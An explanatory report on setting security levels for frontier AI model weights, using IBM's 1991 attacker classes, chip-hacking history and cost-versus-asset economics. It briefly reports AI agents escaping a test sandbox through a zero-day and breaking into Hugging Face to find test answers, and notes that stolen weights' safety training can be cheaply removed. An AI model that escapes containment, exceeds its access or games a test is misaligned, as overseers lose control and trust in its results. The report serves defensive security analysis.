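# Adversary classes, attack cost and asset value in setting security levels for frontier AI model weights

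## What is being protected, and what does it mean to set a security level?

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the file that stores them and enough computing power can run the model. A security level for model weights is a grade of defense, defined by the attackers it should stop. Engineers graded attackers long before AI models were a concern. In 1991, a group at IBM sorted them into three classes, from clever outsiders up to funded organizations. Designers often combine such classes with a rule of thumb that a rational attacker will not spend more on an attack than the target is worth. A frontier model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its day. Whether the classes and the rule still help with such a model depends first on what a thief would get.

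### The file and what a thief needs

During training, computers repeatedly adjust the weights until the model produces useful output. The finished weights are the product of the developer's data, processor time and the techniques its researchers discovered, which makes them expensive. RAND, an American policy research organization, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models, in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading closed model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

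Copying the file costs very little by comparison. Exfiltration, or copying data out of a system without permission, leaves the original in place, so the owner has to detect the copying itself. The file's size makes this easier. RAND put frontier models in the terabytes and expected them to grow. One terabyte takes a little over two hours to cross a one-gigabit-per-second connection. If the developer limits outgoing traffic to a hundredth of that speed, the transfer takes about nine days, which gives a monitoring team a fair chance of noticing.

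According to RAND, a thief who has copied the weights needs only two more things to use them. One is the computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated at under half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words), or about 750 words. At that price, the $78 million reported for GPT-4's training would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output. The other is the architecture, the design that specifies how the weights fit together. Developers find it harder to guard than the weights because an engineer can memorize it and many of the staff need to know it. A thief might also work it out from the structure of the stolen file.

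Keeping the weights in a vault with no network connection would solve much of this, but customers expect to reach the model online at any hour. RAND noted that hardly anyone who works with the weights needs to read all of them, so a developer can build interfaces that let staff and software use the model without being able to copy it.

A developer that serves a model from its own computers filters requests and answers, uses software to watch for misuse, and has staff who can close an abuser's account. These safeguards run on the developer's machines, separately from the weights, so a thief who takes the weights file leaves them behind. The thief does get the model's trained habit of refusing dangerous requests, but anyone who holds the weights can train it away. The literature review in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reports that Lermen and colleagues did this to Llama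 2-Chat 70B, a 2023 model from Meta, with less than $200 of computing, and that Yang and colleagues needed roughly a hundred training examples for a similar result.

Bengio and colleagues report that removing harmful material from the training data, so that the model never learns it, can resist this sort of retraining ten times more effectively than defenses added afterwards, though it may weaken some useful abilities. A stolen copy keeps this protection but doesn't receive later repairs, because the developer can fix flaws only on its own servers.

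Open-weight release, distillation and the theft of research ideas are related to weight theft but call for different defenses. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, as DeepSeek did with its R1 model, and guarding a particular copy then has no benefit. Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, transfers part of the ability without anyone taking the weights. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), three US agencies accuse six firms based in China of doing this on a large scale. Someone who steals research ideas gets no finished model but learns how to build better ones, and *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that some of the most valuable ideas could leak in a casual conversation at a party.

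### The public record of theft

Bengio and colleagues knew of no documented theft of frontier weights as of December 2025, and none appears to have been publicly confirmed between then and early December 2026.

In 2024, RAND listed one certain and one debatable leak of a model that ranked among the best of its day. The models came from Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024, and neither leak could be undone. Both developers had already shared the files with outsiders, so these were failures to keep a circulating copy from spreading further, and nobody had to break into a guarded system. A strict count of thefts can leave them out, but they still matter as evidence about the people a developer gives the file to.

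Most of the breaches that did become public in 2026 involved assets close to the weights but did not expose the weights themselves. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from June 2026, lists several at Anthropic. In the most serious, in April, unauthorized users reached Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had restricted to selected organizations, through a contractor's access. The essay does not mention any copying of the model's weights. A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had accidentally exposed the source code of its Claude Code application.

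In July, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a locked-down test environment by exploiting a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it, and then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were apparently looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, Fortune (2026) reported. In October, criminals twice breached Fireworks, a company that runs AI models for other businesses. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) lists billing records, login secrets, datasets and "other AI-related data" among what the criminals reached. The last phrase is vague, and the company has not said that it covers weights.

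The lack of publicly known thefts should reassure a developer less than it might seem, at least where states are concerned. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and RAND added that most intrusions by advanced, persistent groups last for years before anyone discovers them. A thief may also have no reason to reveal a stolen model, since *Dave Banerjee's Shortform* argues that attackers would not profit from selling public access to one. The post also describes how a developer could recognize a stolen model by typing in a secret trigger phrase and seeing whether it responds. This check works only if the developer can query the model, which would not be possible if an intelligence agency ran its copy in a closed building. The lack of known thefts is better evidence that attackers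 who would want to publish or boast have not succeeded, since their success would be hard to miss.

### What a security level claims

A list of defenses such as encryption, guards, background checks and firewalls, however long, can't establish whether a company's weights are safe. RAND collected 38 ways of getting at them, in nine categories that include unpatched software, bribed employees, wiretaps and physical break-ins, and warned that strength against one category gives no protection against the others. For example, excellent encryption doesn't stop an administrator who has the key and takes a bribe. Some of the attack tools are also cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

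RAND defined its security levels by the attacks they must stop. It described five grades of attack operation, from amateur attempts to the top-priority operations of the most capable states, and defined a matching security level for each as whatever it takes to stop operations of that grade. Each level comes with a list of measures, chosen because attackers of that grade can carry out the attacks those measures counter. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who later extended the scheme to research ideas, call it descriptive. It identifies the defenses an organization would probably need if it wanted to protect a given asset against an adversary of a given capability. They don't take a position on whether the organization should want that protection.

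A security level is also a claim about likelihood, so a developer can meet one and still have its weights stolen. RAND's third level, for instance, describes a "system that can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats". RAND's experts scored the chance that a single operation succeeds, but a developer may face many. If each attempt had a 5 percent chance of success and the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of twenty succeeded would be about 64 percent.

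Setting any security level means deciding which attackers a system must stop and which it need not, a decision called scoping. A developer that aims to stop only criminal gangs has left a determined foreign intelligence service out of scope, even if nobody wrote that down. RAND's own analysis is also limited in scope, since most of its treatment of states assumes a foreign government that steals in secret. RAND says that a company whose own government might move against it on home soil would have a much harder time than the analysis implies.

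Developers also choose a security level for each asset separately. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that pursues the fourth level for its weights but only the second for its research ideas, because it thinks the weights are more likely to be targeted. Protecting everything at the highest level has drawbacks. For research ideas, they expect the top two levels to involve isolated facilities, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel. Bengio and colleagues think that securing hardware supply chains and buildings would probably take years. A developer therefore needs a reason for the level it chooses for each asset, and the traditional method is to compare the cost of an attack with the value of the asset.

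### Attack cost and three kinds of value

A pharmacy safe illustrates both quantities. Suppose a pharmacy keeps its opioids in a safe rated to resist a burglar with hand tools for fifteen minutes. The rating specifies an attacker, a set of tools and a time, not the brand of lock or the thickness of the steel. From this the pharmacist can work out that the safe is good enough if the alarm brings the police in ten minutes. The rating doesn't cover a burglar with a cutting torch, or one who waits for closing time and points a gun at the pharmacist.

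The cost of an attack on model weights is everything the attacker must spend or risk to succeed. It includes money, skilled labor, time and exposure, which is the chance that someone identifies the attacker and responds. This cost varies between attackers. RAND gives the example of an analyst who says that a way of breaking into the Chrome browser costs $500,000 to buy or develop. A state agency that already has the tool pays far less to use it again.

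Asset value is the harder of the two to pin down, because "value" can mean three different amounts. Suppose the opioids would cost the pharmacist $5,000 to replace and the burglar could sell them for $40,000. If people then overdose, the harm to others has no natural upper limit, and neither the pharmacist nor the burglar counts it. The pharmacist won't spend much on a safe to protect $5,000 of stock, but the burglar stands to make $40,000 and will bring better tools than the pharmacist planned for. The neighbors would want a stronger safe than either sum would justify.

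The same distinctions apply to model weights. Their value to the developer comes from what it spent on them and what it earns while nobody else has them. Their value to a thief depends on who the thief is and, if Banerjee is right about public resale, may be nothing like their value to the developer. The harm to others comes from what someone could do with a capable model whose safeguards have been removed. Bengio and colleagues note that reputation, law and markets do not restrain such a person. Developers do not bear most of that harm, so they have less commercial reason to prevent it. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends public funding for security measures that individual companies cannot justify commercially.

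The rule of thumb suits a product like a set-top box that unscrambles pay television. Cracking one gains an attacker some free viewing or a modest trade in pirated subscriptions. A well-funded laboratory could do it but would lose money, so the maker can leave such laboratories out of scope and build for hobbyists and small-time pirates. The same reasoning leads to the opposite result for a frontier model. If the weights are worth billions to a rival company or government, an operation costing many millions still pays, so the developer may not be able to rule out any attacker. Taken literally, the rule would require every such developer to meet the highest security level, against the most capable states, but Bengio and colleagues doubt that private companies have the resources or the information to build adequate protection on their own.

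## What are IBM's three adversary classes, and whom did IBM leave out?

IBM's engineers sorted attackers into classes to decide which of them the company's Transaction Security System had to withstand. The system was a family of encryption hardware sold mainly for financial work, and D. G. Abraham, G. M. Dolan, G. P. Double and J. V. Stevens described it in the *IBM Systems Journal* in 1991. Researchers in chip security were still teaching the classes almost two decades later.

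### What the product protected

The core of the family was the IBM 4755, an adapter card that fitted inside an office computer and did its encryption. The family also included a smart card with a computer and memory on a single chip, according to Kingma (1995), in *Enterprise-Wide Security Architecture and Solutions Presentation Guide*. The standards that IBM (1992) listed when it announced new models show that the intended buyers were financial institutions. They covered the handling of PINs, the authentication of wholesale and retail banking messages and the encryption of wholesale financial messages.

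The asset inside the card was a set of cryptographic keys. Anyone who obtains a bank's keys can read the messages they protect or forge new ones. Ardent Tool's *4755 Cryptographic Adapter*, a page by hobbyists who document old IBM hardware, describes a sealed module that held the keys and was built to resist electromagnetic, chemical and physical attack. A battery preserved the keys when the computer was off, and by default, pulling the card out of the computer erased them.

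Banks had reason to worry about their own staff as well as burglars. Anderson and Kuhn (1996), in *Tamper Resistance*, illustrate this with another device of the period, the VISA security module, essentially a safe containing a small computer that checked customers' PINs. It kept the bank's programmers from seeing the PINs, so when a customer disputed a cash withdrawal, the bank could argue that no employee had known the number. A classification of attackers for this market therefore had to include insiders.

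### The three classes

Anderson and Kuhn reproduce IBM's definitions. Class I consists of clever outsiders. They are often very intelligent but may not know enough about the system, and their equipment is only moderately sophisticated. They usually look for an existing weakness rather than try to create one.

Class II consists of knowledgeable insiders with substantial technical education and experience. Each may understand only parts of the system but could get access to most of it. They often have highly sophisticated instruments for analyzing it.

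Class III attackers are funded organizations. They can assemble heavily funded teams of specialists with complementary skills. These teams can analyze the system in depth, design sophisticated attacks and use the most advanced tools available. They may include Class II attackers.

Because of that last provision, the same person can belong to Class II or Class III. An engineer who steals a bank's keys for personal profit is a Class II attacker. If a foreign intelligence service pays the engineer to do it, the theft becomes part of a Class III attack, even though the engineer has the same access and tools. The intelligence service adds enough money to keep trying after a failure and other specialists who can use what the engineer steals.

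Each class also combines characteristics that needn't occur together. A bribed clerk or cleaner may have access to the building but no technical training, and so fits none of the three descriptions well. The classes aren't strictly ordered by danger either. Skorobogatov, a hardware security researcher at Cambridge, warns in the lecture slides *Tamper resistance and physical attacks* (2006) that insiders could be more dangerous than other attackers because they may know more about the device.

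### The scoping decision

IBM left out Class III. *A Taxonomy of Attacks on Secure Devices* (Rae and Wildman, 2003) summarizes the 1991 paper's requirement: the system should be secure against Classes I and II but need not be secure against Class III. Rae and Wildman consider the classes useful for setting "reasonableness" bounds on an evaluation. Without such bounds, a tester could keep imagining richer attackers with better instruments.

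If an intelligence service extracted the keys from an IBM card, the bank would suffer the same loss as from any other theft, but the design would still have met its requirement.

The requirement was still demanding. Class II attackers are trained specialists who have excellent tools and may have access to most of the system, so a company that defends only against outside hackers falls well short of the standard IBM set for an office adapter card in 1991.

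Cost is the most likely reason IBM stopped there. Anderson and Kuhn judged that protection of the kind used in the nuclear industry was orders of magnitude more expensive and inconvenient than even major banks would accept. In *Physical Security Devices for Computer Subsystems*, the IBM engineer Weingart later tried to match protection methods to attack methods in complexity and cost, so that each system could have protection worth its price. That approach leads easily to the rule of thumb that compares the cost of an attack with the value of the asset.

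Skorobogatov's doctoral thesis on chip security, *Semi-invasive attacks* (2005), gives another reason why a chip maker might worry less about the strongest attackers. Cheap attacks are the most severe threat because many people can repeat them. Only a very well-funded laboratory can carry out an attack that needs a multimillion-dollar investment, and it is unlikely to give the results away. Such laboratories also tend to work with governments or large chip manufacturers and to refuse untrustworthy customers.

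This reassures the maker of a pay-television card, who loses money when thousands of viewers copy an attack, but it offers little reassurance to a model developer, because a laboratory that steals the weights has the whole model even if it tells nobody.

A scoping decision can also go out of date. Weingart wrote in 2000 that whether physical protection is adequate depends on when someone evaluates it, and that the evaluation has to be repeated periodically. The US government planned to re-evaluate its own standard for cryptographic hardware every five years. Weingart observed that the data on computers was becoming more valuable, that the common attacker was becoming more skilled, and that universities were acquiring the equipment for working on chips at microscopic scale.

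### Six levels of protection

Skorobogatov credits the same IBM article with a companion to the attacker classes, a scale that classifies devices by how hard they are to break. Its six levels are ZERO, LOW, MODL, MOD, MODH and HIGH, with MODL, MOD and MODH dividing the moderate range. The table combines equipment costs from the 2005 thesis, total costs and attack times from the 2006 slides, and revised times from Skorobogatov's *Tamper resistance and hardware security* (2009).

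| Level | Typical devices | Skorobogatov 2005: equipment cost | Skorobogatov 2006: total cost | Skorobogatov 2006: attack time | Skorobogatov 2009: attack time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZERO | Simple control chip with its program in a separate, open memory chip | No figure | Under €100 | Under an hour | Minutes to hours |
| LOW | Control chip with an unpublished read-out method | Up to £1,000 | Hundreds of euros | Hours to days | Hours to days |
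| MODL | Control chip with some security features; cheap plug-in keys that unlock software | Up to £3,000 | Thousands of euros | Days to weeks | Days to weeks |
| MOD | Smart cards; high-security control chips | Up to £30,000 | Tens of thousands of euros | Weeks to months | Weeks to months |
| MODH | High-end smart cards; secure custom chips | Up to £150,000 | Hundreds of thousands of euros | Weeks to months | Months to years |
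| HIGH | Military and bank equipment | Total cost possibly over £1 million | Over €1 million | Months to years | Years |

The figures in the table are best read as Skorobogatov's estimates for the chips of the 2000s, attached to an older set of names. The sums of money are not 1991 prices, since he gave them in pounds in 2005 and changed to euros, which did not exist in 1991, a year later. By 2009 phrases such as "very high cost" had replaced the sums, and the time for a MODH device had grown from weeks or months to months or years. The names may predate the 1991 article, since Weingart cites a 1990 scheme for evaluating physical security that Double, who co-wrote the 1991 article, helped to write.

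Skorobogatov's 2005 thesis also connects the levels to the classes. At MOD, only Class II attackers can afford the attack. At MODH, the attack may require a group of them with complementary skills. At HIGH, only large organizations such as chip manufacturers and government-funded laboratories can carry it out. On this scale, a device would need to be at HIGH to resist Classes I and II, as IBM decided its device should, because a group of Class II attackers can still break one at MODH.

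A device rated HIGH defeats every known attack, but it is not unbreakable. A team of specialists could do research to find a new attack, with no certainty of success. The rating depends on which attacks the evaluators know about at the time, so it can be badly wrong if somebody thinks of one they did not.

### A $300 attack on a leading secure chip

In 1996 Anderson and Kuhn reported such an attack on the DS5002FP, a Dallas Semiconductor security chip used in payment terminals and pay-television equipment. The chip encrypted everything it stored in outside memory and kept the key in an on-chip register that an alarm could erase. One version had an extra metal layer against probing. Dallas Semiconductor advertised "the most sophisticated security features available in any microcontroller", and a European signals security agency had described the chip's product series as the most secure processors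 on general sale.

Kuhn broke it in a student laboratory at the University of Erlangen-Nürnberg. He used an ordinary personal computer, a circuit built from less than $100 of standard parts and a test clip costing about $200. Designing the attack and running the experiments took less than three months. The method yielded all the secrets of some pay-television systems and defeated a code lock that Germany's federal information security agency had offered as a challenge.

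Kuhn fed the chip trial inputs and learned from its visible reactions how it interpreted them, until he could make it output its own memory. He did not have to open the chip or find a mathematical flaw in its encryption. Anderson and Kuhn say that the designers and evaluators had clearly not considered this possibility. The metal layer and the erasable key did not help because they guarded against different attacks.

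Anderson and Kuhn classify this as the work of a Class I opponent. That fits Kuhn's budget and position as an outsider with common laboratory tools, but it fits less well with the idea that outsiders may not know enough about the system. Kuhn learned enough in under three months by experimenting on the product, which suggests that attackers' ignorance is a poor defense when anyone can buy a sample.

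The $300 also understates the cost of the attack, because it covers only the equipment. If three months of a skilled engineer's time cost $15,000, the labor would cost fifty times as much as the parts. But an attacker pays for most of that labor only once. Anyone who later copies the method needs the parts and some instructions, so a designer can infer little about the cost of the hundredth success from the cost of the first.

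The case also fits poorly into the table of levels. The 2006 slides give the DS5002FP as an example of protection at level MOD or MODH, where Skorobogatov puts the total cost of an attack at tens or hundreds of thousands of euros. Kuhn took under three months, which is consistent with those levels, but the equipment would have been cheap even for level LOW. Skorobogatov acknowledges that the division into levels is relative, that some products designed to be very secure have flaws, and that technical progress makes attacks cheaper on devices already in use.

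Anderson and Kuhn concluded that commercial security hardware needed hostile testing, in which independent experts try to break a device before criminals do. They found it remarkable that the claims made for smart cards had gone untested for so long. Pay-television products did not undergo hostile testing until pirates attacked them after they went on sale.

### Rented equipment and borrowed access

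IBM's definitions classify attackers partly by their equipment, but attackers can use equipment they could never buy. Anderson and Kuhn give the example of a focused ion beam workstation, which can cut and redraw the microscopic wiring of a chip. Semiconductor companies rented out time on these workstations, so attackers outside Class III could use them despite their price of several million dollars in 1996. Anderson and Kuhn understood that pay-television pirates were doing so.

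Class I attackers had also sometimes gained access to professional equipment through student projects. Several hundred professionally equipped semiconductor laboratories existed around the world, some in universities. Anderson and Kuhn bought everything they needed to expose a working smart-card chip for $30 in a pharmacy. A designer who assumes that only rich organizations have expensive tools is making an assumption about the rental market, which can change even if the chip stays the same.

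Access can be separated from expertise in the same way. IBM's later 4758 was the leading commercial cryptographic processor of the early 2000s. According to *Tamper Resistance*, a chapter in the third edition of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, it was the first commercial product to pass evaluation at the highest level of tamper resistance the US government then set. Researchers still found a way to extract keys through the software IBM supplied for it, using a $995 ready-made circuit board. They warned that a dishonest branch manager with a technically minded teenager could repeat the attack in a few hours.

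In this scenario, the manager uses an insider's access to help a teenager who has an outsider's equipment. Neither is a knowledgeable insider by IBM's definition, but together they could defeat a device that had passed the hardest physical test available. A designer using the classes would have to consider such combinations separately, because the definitions mention recruitment only by funded organizations.

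### Unsupervised access

Anderson and Kuhn say the critical question is always whether the opponent can get unsupervised access to the device. If not, fairly simple measures may be enough. For example, a service engineer could disable the alarm in a VISA security module on one visit and take the keys on the next. Banks did not see this as a problem because they kept the modules under observation in a computer room and closely controlled service visits.

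Pay-television cards, phone SIM cards and the remote locks of cars are in a much worse position because their makers hand them to the public. An attacker can take one home, work on it for months and buy another after ruining it. Anderson and Kuhn report that a Cambridge team reconstructed the design of the Intel 80386, a widely used computer processor, in two weeks, and that the technique usually uses up about six copies of a chip before the result is right.

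Rae and Wildman made access one of the main dimensions of their own classification. They distinguish attackers who possess a device and can open it, those who can handle it but not break its seals, those who can only come near it, and those who can only communicate with it over a network. Access is independent of the attacker's class, since a funded organization may have only a network connection while a teenager has a pay-television card in hand.

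The same scheme, applied to model weights, separates people whom the developer might otherwise treat alike. A customer who uses a model online has network access to the developer's servers. A data center technician can handle the machines and may be able to open them. Supervision can limit what the technician does, much as the banks limited their service engineers, but it can't limit what someone does to a machine after carrying it out of the building.

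Anderson and Kuhn found little reason to trust any chip once a Class III opponent has unsupervised access to it. A senior official at a military agency, who had read a draft of their paper, confirmed that chip contents cannot be kept from a capable, motivated opponent and that "at most one can impose cost and delay". A senior scientist at a leading chip maker held a similar opinion. Both sources are anonymous and were talking about the chips of 1996, so their view is not conclusive about today's best hardware. It does fit the practice of the time, when even the designers of nuclear weapons surrounded their electronic locks with armed guards.

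The only packages Anderson and Kuhn knew of that were designed to resist such an opponent while unattended came from arms control. One held seismic sensors for verifying a nuclear test ban. Engineers fitted the sensors into a steel tube, lowered it into a drill hole and filled the hole with concrete, so the sensors would probably detect any attempt to dig them out. Inspectors also made random visits. The design relied heavily on detecting interference, which is easier than preventing it.

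Defenses that only raise an attacker's costs or delay the attack can still be worth paying for. If a device takes ten years to break and a more secure successor replaces it after three, Skorobogatov considers the defense successful. Delay also gives an alarm time to work, so Weingart requires physical security to combine a low probability of a successful attack with a high probability of detection. A bank that discovers a break-in can change its keys even after a thief has copied them, but a model developer has no equivalent remedy once a thief has copied the weights.

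## What does the cost-versus-asset rule say, and why does it suit consumer devices?

Under the cost-versus-asset rule of thumb, a rational attacker will not pay more for an attack than the asset is worth. Readers may mistake the rule for IBM's because it can appear directly after IBM's three classes.

### Whose rule it is

*Hardware Engines for Bus Encryption* (Elbaz, Torres and colleagues, 2007) combines the two in a study of the bus, the wiring that carries instructions and data between a processor and a separate memory chip. In the phones and pay-television decoders of the time, the bus usually carried everything unencrypted, so anyone who attached probes to the circuit board could copy software or paid content at almost no cost. The paper compares circuits that encrypt the traffic before it leaves the processor. These circuits slow the device down, by an estimated 25 percent according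 to the developers of one academic design, AEGIS. Elbaz and colleagues considered the overheads of existing designs unacceptable. Such overheads give designers a strong reason to work out which attackers they can ignore.

Elbaz and colleagues, three of whom worked for the chip maker STMicroelectronics, quote IBM's definitions and then add a rule for the consumer market. They reason that a hacker should not spend more on an attack than "the price of the protected entity" or the expected profit. They conclude that only Class II attackers and attacks matter, which leaves out Class III. The rule's wording is their own, since it comes after the quotation ends and Anderson and Kuhn reproduced the same definitions in 1996 without it.

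Elbaz and colleagues' conclusion also assumes that a Class III attack costs more than a consumer product can repay, but they don't put a price on any attack or any protected content. They sort attacks by technique, including those that probe the bus and excluding those that cut deep into the chip. They don't explain why they also exclude Class I, but presumably it's because a design that stops trained specialists stops amateurs too. The best-known attack they describe is Kuhn's $300 break of the DS5002FP security chip, which Anderson and Kuhn counted as Class I work. The rule depends on what an attack costs, and the attacker's class is a rough guide to that at best.

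A maker can raise that cost by encrypting more bits at a time, as the chip's later redesign did. The DS5002FP encrypted eight bits at a time, so Kuhn had only 256 possible values to try for each encrypted instruction. Its successor, the DS5240, encrypts 64 bits at a time, which gives about 18 billion billion possible values. Trying them all at a million per second would take more than half a million years, so an attacker would have to find a shortcut or attack something else.

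### What the attacker spends and what the defender spends

Under the rule, an attacker will spend no more than the asset is worth to them, so the defender has to make a successful attack cost more than that. For example, if a pirate could earn $40,000 from the software in a decoder, the maker needs a design that costs more than $40,000 to break. The rule doesn't specify how much the maker should spend on that design, which might take a $2,000 change or a $200,000 one.

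The cost-versus-asset rule concerns the attacker's budget and the attacker's gain. It differs from the rule that a defense should not cost more than the asset it protects, which concerns the defender's budget and usually the owner's valuation. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, quotes a textbook version of this second rule, the "principle of adequate protection", under which computer items "must be protected to a degree consistent with their value". Herley finds this too vague to help anyone decide which attacks to neglect.

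Smart cards show how far apart the manufacturer's and the attacker's budgets can be. *The role of cost in the integration of security features*, a student essay by Anagnostopoulos from 2013–14, estimates that a smart-card chip costs about 60 euro cents to mass-produce, and that making it 10 percent larger to fit more security features raises this to 64 cents. It also cites costs of €75,000 to €370,000 for attacks that physically penetrate a chip. Over 100 million cards, the extra four cents comes to €4 million, before any spending on design and testing. Whether a feature deters attackers is therefore a separate question from whether it is worth its price.

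### The rule as a formula

The idea that criminals weigh gains against costs is much older than the survey. Schechter and Smith, in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, build on the economist Gary Becker's 1968 model of crime, which subtracts the expected punishment from the expected gain. For an attack on a product that exists in many copies, the comparison looks like this:

**p·n·v > F + n·c**

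An attacker who wants money goes ahead only if the expected gain, on the left, exceeds the cost, on the right. In the gain, *p* is the chance of success with each copy, *n* is the number of copies exploited, and *v* is the gain from each successful one. In the cost, *F* is the one-time cost of finding a method, and *c* is the cost of applying it to each copy.

For a single device (*n* = 1), the formula reduces to the rule that Elbaz and colleagues state, with an allowance for failure. For many devices, it gives a break-even number of copies, *F* divided by (*p·v* − *c*). If a copy costs more to exploit than it brings in on average, the attacker cannot recover the fixed cost, however many copies they exploit.

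Attackers' costs are easy to undercount. Herley argues that they should include the cost of finding suitable victims and turning access into money, and that the gain should be averaged over all attempts, including failed ones. Punishment is also a cost, as is the profit the attacker could have made doing something else.

*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar model, in which an attack is worth the profit per exploit times the number of people affected, minus the cost of finding the flaw and developing the exploit. This explains why criminals neglect obscure software. An exploit for a program with 10,000 users probably costs less to develop than one for a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times less.

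### One pay-television card and five thousand

Some early pay-television cards cost so little to attack that the formula hardly mattered. According to Anderson and Kuhn, the cards started with all channels enabled, and the broadcaster sent signals to switch off the ones a subscriber had not paid for. The card needed a special voltage, supplied through one of its metal contacts, to record the change. Subscribers who covered that contact with tape could cancel their subscriptions and keep watching. Later cards generated the voltage on the chip itself, so an attacker had to find the right components under a microscope and destroy them with a laser or similar tool. This raised the cost of the attack but did not make it impossible.

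In this example with invented figures, breaking a card of the later kind costs $50,000 in skilled work and laboratory time. Once someone has the method, each pirate card costs $20 to make, and nine in ten work. A household that breaks a card for its own use saves a $500 subscription. A pirate who sells cards charges $100 each and gets paid only for those that work.

| Case | Copies (*n*) | Gain per copy (*v*) | Fixed cost (*F*) | Cost per copy (*c*) | Expected gain | Total cost | Profit or loss |
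|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One household | 1 | $500 | $50,000 | $20 | $450 | $50,020 | −$49,570 |
| Pirate business | 5,000 | $100 | $50,000 | $20 | $450,000 | $150,000 | +$300,000 |
| Pirate faces a harder chip | 5,000 | $100 | $500,000 | $20 | $450,000 | $600,000 | −$150,000 |
| Each copy needs separate work | 5,000 | $100 | $50,000 | $200 | $450,000 | $1,050,000 | −$600,000 |
| Vendor stops sales early | 500 | $100 | $50,000 | $20 | $45,000 | $60,000 | −$15,000 |

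For a household, the rule works as Elbaz and colleagues describe. The attack costs $50,000, a hundred times the value of the $500 subscription, so the vendor can ignore it. But the same card is badly underprotected against a pirate who sells copies, because the pirate breaks even at 715 copies and makes a $300,000 profit on 5,000. The vendor therefore needs to compare the cost of the attack with what a pirate could earn from all the copies, rather than with the price of one subscription.

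With 5,000 customers, the pirate can afford a fixed cost of up to $350,000, so the vendor should design against an attacker with that budget. The last three rows show different ways to do this. A chip that is harder to break raises the fixed cost, while a design that forces separate work on every copy removes the pirate's advantage from scale. The vendor can also keep the same chip and replace the cards before the pirate has sold enough copies to recover the fixed cost. In each case, a laboratory that would have to spend several million dollars stays out of scope, provided the pirate market doesn't grow.

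The formula leaves out the vendor's losses. If all 5,000 buyers would otherwise have paid for the $500 subscription, the vendor loses $2.5 million, more than eight times the pirate's profit. The rule predicts whether the pirate will attack, but the vendor needs to know its own loss to judge how much an attack would matter.

Real products can reach much larger numbers. Anagnostopoulos cites an estimate of at least a billion MIFARE cards, a brand common in public transport. If criminals exploited 1 percent of them for one euro each, they would take €10 million.

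A system's design determines how many copies one break exposes. *Attack Once, Compromise All?* (Hetzel, Nemes and Müller-Quade, 2026) counts how many people each secret would expose if an attacker could obtain any one secret on request. It compares two ways of checking that an encryption key belongs to the person who claims it. In one, everybody relies on a central authority, so stealing that authority's key exposes them all. In the other, users vouch for one another. In one such network, which had 39,796 keys in 2009, stealing the best-connected user's key would have directly affected 965 others, or about 2.4 percent. Similarly, if a television company puts the same secret in all its cards, a pirate can spread the fixed cost over all the company's customers.

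### Thieves who reuse a method

Schechter and Smith warn that an organization can still be a target even if finding a flaw in its systems would cost a thief more than the thief could steal from it. If other organizations use the same software, the thief will count what could be stolen from all of them. Schechter and Smith analyze a "serial thief", who uses one undisclosed flaw against one victim after another until somebody discovers and repairs it.

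In the simplest case, where all victims are alike, the flaw is worth the expected profit from one attempted theft divided by the chance that an attempt exposes the flaw. Suppose each victim holds $10,000, four in five attempts succeed, and each attempt carries a 1 percent risk of a punishment equivalent to a $100,000 fine. The expected profit per attempt is $7,000. If each attempt has a 5 percent chance of exposing the flaw, the thief can expect to use it twenty times on average, which makes it worth $140,000. A thief who spent $50,000 finding the flaw would expect to lose money by targeting only one victim, but to make $90,000 by using it until it was exposed.

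By the same calculation, defenders can make a flaw less valuable by raising the chance of discovery, as well as by strengthening their security. If they double that chance to 10 percent, the flaw is worth only $70,000. Victims who share information about break-ins therefore protect one another, because each report makes the thief's method less valuable.

Schechter and Smith also consider thieves who attack many victims at once, before anyone can distribute a fix. These thieves could lose everything if one intrusion is detected, so each additional victim adds both loot and risk. If each victim adds a tenth of a percentage point to the chance of losing everything, the most profitable number of victims is about 500. That number is higher when victims have identical defenses, because a thief who has got past one undetected runs little extra risk with the next. Consumer devices are ideal targets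 in this respect, because manufacturers make millions of identical copies.

### What consumer markets get right

Despite the trouble with scale, the rule suits consumer devices better than most things because their makers can often estimate and influence the quantities in the formula.

Most people who attack these devices at scale want money. Carlini and colleagues note that computer attacks were not always motivated by money. They attribute the Morris worm, an early program that spread itself across the internet, to curiosity, and mention hackers who changed the US Department of Justice's website to read "Department of Injustice" in 1996. A hobbyist who enjoys breaking a card will spend months on it unpaid. But selling thousands of pirate cards is a business, and someone who runs it at a loss will probably stop.

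The amounts are also small, and the vendor knows them fairly well because it sets the subscription price. Attackers often get less than the apparent value. Herley notes that banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so password thieves need to recruit people who will accept the money and forward it irreversibly. Criminals could sell access to hijacked home computers for about $100 to $180 per thousand, or less than 20 cents each. Banks also limit daily spending on each card, which caps *v* even if someone breaks the chip.

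Vendors can replace the devices. A television company can defeat a pirate's method by sending out new cards, and a bank can cancel a single stolen card at little cost. But Anagnostopoulos estimates that replacing every card at once in a large system could take more than half a year and cost many millions or even billions of euros, and thinks most companies in that position would go bankrupt. The assumption that vendors can replace devices therefore holds for routine replacement and occasional theft, but is weakest after a break that affects every card, when vendors most need to replace them.

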